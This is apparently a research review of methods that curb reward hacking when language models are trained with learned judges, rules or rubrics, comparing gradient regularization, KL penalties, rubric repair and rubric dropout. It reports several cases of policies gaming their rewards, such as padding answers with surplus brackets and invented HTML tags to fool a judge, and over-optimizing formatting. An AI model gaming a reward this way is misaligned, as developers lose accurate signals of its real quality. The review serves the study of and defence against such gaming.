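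The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof. On a summarization task, with a gold reward model standing in for people, the gradient, the sharpness of the peak and the reward model's error all fell together once the reward had stabilized. With strong gradient regularization, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses than it had been at the start of training, without being retrained, because the policy had moved to responses it could judge more accurately. So restraining the optimizer can have some of the same effect as improving the reward.

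### A restraint that changes the curve

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence. Ackermann and colleagues seem to have reached a better curve by keeping the KL penalty but replacing its reference policy with the current policy about every 200 steps, much as DeepSeek did when training R1-Zero. Each round continued well after the reward had leveled off, which gave the policy time to settle on a flatter peak.

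With these resets, a 1-billion-parameter model from the older Pythia family beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% with a fixed reference model and a carefully tuned penalty. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the resets made almost no difference (82.0% against 82.5%).

In the Pythia experiment, training with resets and training with a weaker penalty reached similar proxy rewards, but the gold score was much higher with resets, and no fixed β matched it. In theory the two should work equally well, because at the ideal optimum k rounds of training at a given β lead to the same policy as one round at β/k. The path the policy takes during training can therefore matter even when the final objective is equivalent.

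### The same restraints under three kinds of reward

The main comparison uses two tasks. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the figures give accuracy on the test problems. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, they give the share of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference response. GPT-4.1 Nano also supplied the comparisons used to train the reward model.

| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
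|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules (GSM8K) | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules (GSM8K) | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge (GSM8K) | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge (GSM8K) | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Learned reward model (AlpacaFarm) | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model (AlpacaFarm) | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
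| Learned reward model (AlpacaFarm) | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

With rule-based rewards, the KL penalty made almost no difference to the larger policy and lowered the smaller one's accuracy by about 8 points. This is consistent with many developers' choice to drop the penalty for mathematics. With a judge, the larger policy ended far below its starting accuracy when the penalty was dropped. Policies trained without the penalty learned to exploit the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer and mostly had to compare it with the policy's.

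The rules and the judge scored the same GSM8K problems, so the two remedies can be compared directly. The next table starts from the worst option, a judge with no regularization, and shows the points gained by each change.

| Change | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Add a KL penalty | +3.5 | +53.6 |
| Add gradient regularization | +20.3 | +65.9 |
| Replace the judge with rules | +31.4 | +71.0 |
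| Replace the judge and add gradient regularization | +35.5 | +73.8 |

Fixing the reward helped more than restraining the optimizer at both policy sizes, but either remedy alone gave most of the gain from using both. Adding gradient regularization to rules gained only 3 or 4 points, while switching to rules when gradient regularization was already in place gained 8 points for the larger policy and 15 for the smaller one. So a developer who can write an accurate check should do that first. Regularization helps much more when no such check is available.

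The learned reward model had no exact reward to switch to, but Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole AlpacaFarm procedure three times at 1.5 billion parameters, each time with a new starting policy and a new reward model. The KL penalty gave win rates of 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, and gradient regularization gave 28.3%, 29.2% and 40.2%. Within each repetition, the two restraints differed by no more than about 3 points, while the best and worst repetitions differed by 12 or 13. The reward model and the starting policy together therefore mattered more than the type of restraint, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward model from that of the starting policy.

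Gradient regularization had its largest advantage when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, periodic resets did slightly better, at 42.4%. This is consistent with the idea that restraining the optimizer partly makes up for errors in the reward.

### Whether the rules needed restraint or better weights

The gain from gradient regularization under rule-based rewards doesn't necessarily show that even an exact check needs a restraint, because this reward scored formatting as well as correctness. A correct GSM8K answer earned up to 2 points, while formatting could earn up to 3. Without regularization, the policy concentrated on the formatting, which was easier to learn. With gradient regularization, it followed the format slightly less well and solved more problems.

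A developer could probably have achieved something similar by lowering the points for formatting, but the study didn't test this. As with partial credit for rubrics, the problem came from adding up several rewards that were each accurate on their own.

The same pattern appeared on MATH, a harder set of problems, where formatting could earn only 1 point. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters reached 57.6% with gradient regularization and 54.8% without it. With the problems split into five groups by difficulty, the unregularized policy got worse on every group except the easiest between steps 250 and 1,000, while the regularized one improved on all five.

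Ackermann and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking because the policy earned its reward by focusing on easy problems. That is a loose use of the term, since a correct answer to an easy problem should be rewarded. The decline could also be ordinary overfitting or instability, which restraining the optimizer might reduce even if the reward had no flaws.

The comparison with the KL penalty is fairer for the learned reward model, where the researchers tuned the penalty's strength, than for the mathematics runs, where they did not. There they set β to 0.05, 50 times the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. A weaker penalty would probably have lowered the small policy's score by less than 8 points under rule-based rewards, though it might also have done less to protect the judge. Among the mathematics runs, only those with the smallest policy used several random seeds, and no policy in any experiment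 had more than 3 billion parameters.

### How much a better judge is worth

Ackermann and colleagues also compared restraining the optimizer with improving the reward. They trained the smallest policy on GSM8K with judges of different strengths. With gradient regularization and a judge of 1.5 billion parameters, it reached about the same accuracy as it did without regularization and with a judge of 4 billion parameters from a newer generation of Qwen models.

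Training took 84 minutes instead of 88, a small saving. The saving could be much larger if the better judge were a frontier model billed per response. A stronger grader also greatly reduced exploitation in the rubric experiments, so developers who use rubrics may face a similar choice, but nobody has measured how much regularization they would need to match the effect of a stronger grader.

The rate surely depends on what kind of mistakes the judge makes. Gradient regularization helps when errors form sharp peaks in the reward, but the paper that proposes it warns that it could make matters worse if a peak is flat but wrong. The paper reports no such case, but the arithmetic verifier that accepted any response containing "python" may have been one. Once a policy uses the word every time, the gradient is close to zero and the penalty has little effect.

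A flat error would also make the gradient a less reliable warning of hacking. In the run with the judge, the gradient grew as hacking began, but on a flat error it might stay small throughout. This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof that no restraint based only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors, and it is a reason to audit some responses as well.

### When a check recognizes only one right action

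A rule can also wrongly reject good answers even when everything it accepts is correct. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reward for agents that operate phones and websites by looking at the screen. The training data are recordings of people completing tasks. At each step, the agent sees the recorded screen and proposes an action, and a program rewards it if the action matches what the person did.

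A match is good evidence that the action was right, but a mismatch is only weak evidence that it was wrong. For example, a person may have opened a shopping cart by clicking its icon when a menu item would have worked just as well. The researchers call this kind of reward partially verifiable.

They prove a lower bound on the chance that the agent completes a whole task when it acts by itself:

success ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − m − v)

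H is the number of steps, m is the share of recorded steps on which the agent matches the person, and v is the share on which it chooses a different but valid action. C measures how far the agent strays from the recorded screens. It is 1 if the agent reaches the same mix of screens as in the recordings, and larger if it reaches some screens more often.

Suppose an agent matches the person 90% of the time on a ten-step task with C equal to 1. The bound guarantees success on at least 80% of tasks if 8% of the agent's actions are valid alternatives, but on at least 20% if only 2% are. The training score is 90% in both cases, so it is a poor guide to how well the agent will do unless v and C stay fairly stable.

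A KL penalty toward a model trained on the recordings limits how often the agent chooses a different action from the person's, and it keeps the agent closer to familiar screens. A mathematics problem has one step and one right answer, so errors can't build up and there are no valid alternatives. This may be why dropping the penalty causes fewer problems in mathematics.

The bound explains the direction of the effect much better than its size. One of its terms divides by the probability of the rarest screen in the data. If each of 40,000 recorded steps had its own screen, C could exceed 50,000 on a ten-step task even with a very tight limit of 0.01 nats per step, which would make the guarantee useless.

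Yang and colleagues also report that a moderate penalty worked best in their experiments. Their complete method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate by 15.6 points on AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks. That gain can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the method also improves the training signal. It discards recorded steps that another model could rarely reproduce, and clicks that missed their intended target. It also gives less weight to updates that discourage an action, since the action may have been valid.

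A more direct way to fix the reward would be to let the agent act on live websites and phones and check whether it completes the task. The method was designed partly to avoid that expense, so restraint here is partly a cheaper substitute for a better check.

### Repairing a rubric before training

Rubrics give developers more ways to fix the reward, because they can rewrite a faulty criterion. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang and colleagues present RubricArmor, a method that looks for faults before training begins. One language model attacks the rubric by writing an answer intended to meet every criterion but fail the task. If the grader gives that answer full marks and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect, another model rewrites the rubric. The method accepts the new version only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria remain. It stops after seven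 rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted change.

The repaired rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. They were barely longer than the originals, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers.

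Three policies were then trained on 2,000 user requests. In length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a policy with 3 billion parameters rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with the repaired rubrics, compared with 18.2% with the original rubrics and 22.8% with the best competing rubrics. A stronger policy reached 42.4% with the repaired rubrics and 42.2% with the best competing rubrics, so the advantage almost disappeared.

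These runs are a weak test of resistance to hacking. With 128 requests per batch and three passes through the data, each run lasted only about 47 updates. In the medical run that *Rubric Dropout* describes, quality peaked at around step 240. The settings differ, but the policies here may not have had time to exploit the weaker rubrics. Every run also used the same small KL penalty (β = 0.001), so the results can't show whether a better rubric reduces the need for one.

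### Revising a rubric during training

A policy may find faults in the reward that no attacker anticipated. MetaRubric, a two-part method from Fan and Yoon, addresses these by changing the reward during training.

The first part makes it harder to earn credit for something the response doesn't contain. The grader separately scores each criterion on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. A small separate model also tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only the response, and the policy earns a bonus when that model answers correctly.

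The second part updates the rubric between stages of training. Types of criteria that the policy often fails get more weight, but never so much that a minor requirement outranks an essential one. A language model may also reword one unclear criterion per stage. The new wording is used only if it makes the grader agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out responses and a review finds that the requirement's meaning hasn't changed.

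With a 4-billion-parameter policy, MetaRubric reached 78.4% accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, compared with 72.4% for ordinary GRPO. On the accuracy measure for the difficult HealthBench prompts, it scored 13.0, compared with 10.6 for GRPO. But Dr. GRPO, which removes two normalizing steps from GRPO, reached 76.6% and 13.3. Changing the optimizer therefore produced much of the same improvement, although Dr. GRPO isn't designed as a restraint.

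When Fan and Yoon trained a new policy on the final version of the rubric, it scored 9.0 on HealthBench, barely above the untrained model's 8.8 and below the result for ordinary GRPO. They conclude that the order of the revisions matters, because each one addresses the errors the policy is making at the time. If so, MetaRubric doesn't produce a better rubric that other developers can reuse. Chance could also explain some of these differences, since each result comes from one run.

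### Hiding criteria at random

Rubric Dropout is harder to classify. At each step, it hides a random share of the criteria and scores the responses on the rest. It uses the same criteria for all responses to the same prompt, so their scores remain comparable.

Hiding some of the criteria at each step changes the reward without making it more accurate. On average, before GRPO rescales the scores, it only shrinks every difference between responses by the same proportion. But it also affects how consistently a response earns its advantage. Suppose one response leads its group because of a single criterion worth 10 points, and another leads because of ten criteria worth 1 point each. With half the criteria hidden, both leads average 5 points, but the first disappears on about half the steps, while the second is nearly always close to 5. A trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore reinforced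 much less consistently than a broad improvement, so the method works more like restraining the optimizer than fixing the reward.

Yang and colleagues tested it on prompts and rubrics from outside the training data. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for a policy with 8 billion parameters.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
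|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Quality still rose and then fell in every science run, but it fell less with dropout. By step 600, it had dropped about 16 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 22 without dropout. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria was too much, and the late average fell to 27.7, slightly below that of the run without dropout.

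In science, stopping early would have helped much more than dropout. The ordinary run peaked at 67.5, about 10 points above the best late average with dropout. That peak is the highest of many noisy measurements, so it is somewhat inflated, but not by enough to explain the difference. Knowing when to stop is difficult, but developers could use the stronger judge to decide. It costs 20 times as much as the training judge, but they would need it only for occasional checks.

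Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens ordinary dropout. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and hides each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons.

Some of these differences are probably noise. Yang and colleagues ran one medical setting twice with a 4-billion-parameter policy and half the criteria hidden. The first run averaged 26.2 late in training, 3 points above the run without dropout. The second averaged 23.1, which is no improvement. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, but it comes from a single pair of runs.

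### Comparisons on equal terms

No study has yet tested a repaired rubric against a well-tuned restraint with the same policy, prompts and computing budget. RubricArmor describes its method as complementary to Rubric Dropout but doesn't combine or compare the two. The published MetaRubric settings have no KL penalty. Yang and colleagues compared dropout only with ordinary training and with a method that reweights the criteria, and the reweighting did worse than no intervention.

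For rubrics, the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to a direct comparison. Changing how the criteria were combined limited the damage, while a KL penalty limited it only by preventing learning. This favors fixing the reward, at least over adding a KL penalty. None of these rubric studies tried gradient regularization, which did much better than a KL penalty when a judge scored mathematics.

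A fair test would train the same policy on the original and repaired rubrics, and try each with no restraint, a tuned KL penalty, gradient regularization and dropout. Outside judges, preferably including some doctors if the task is medical, would need to score every run throughout training, because a comparison at a single step could favor whichever method learns more slowly.
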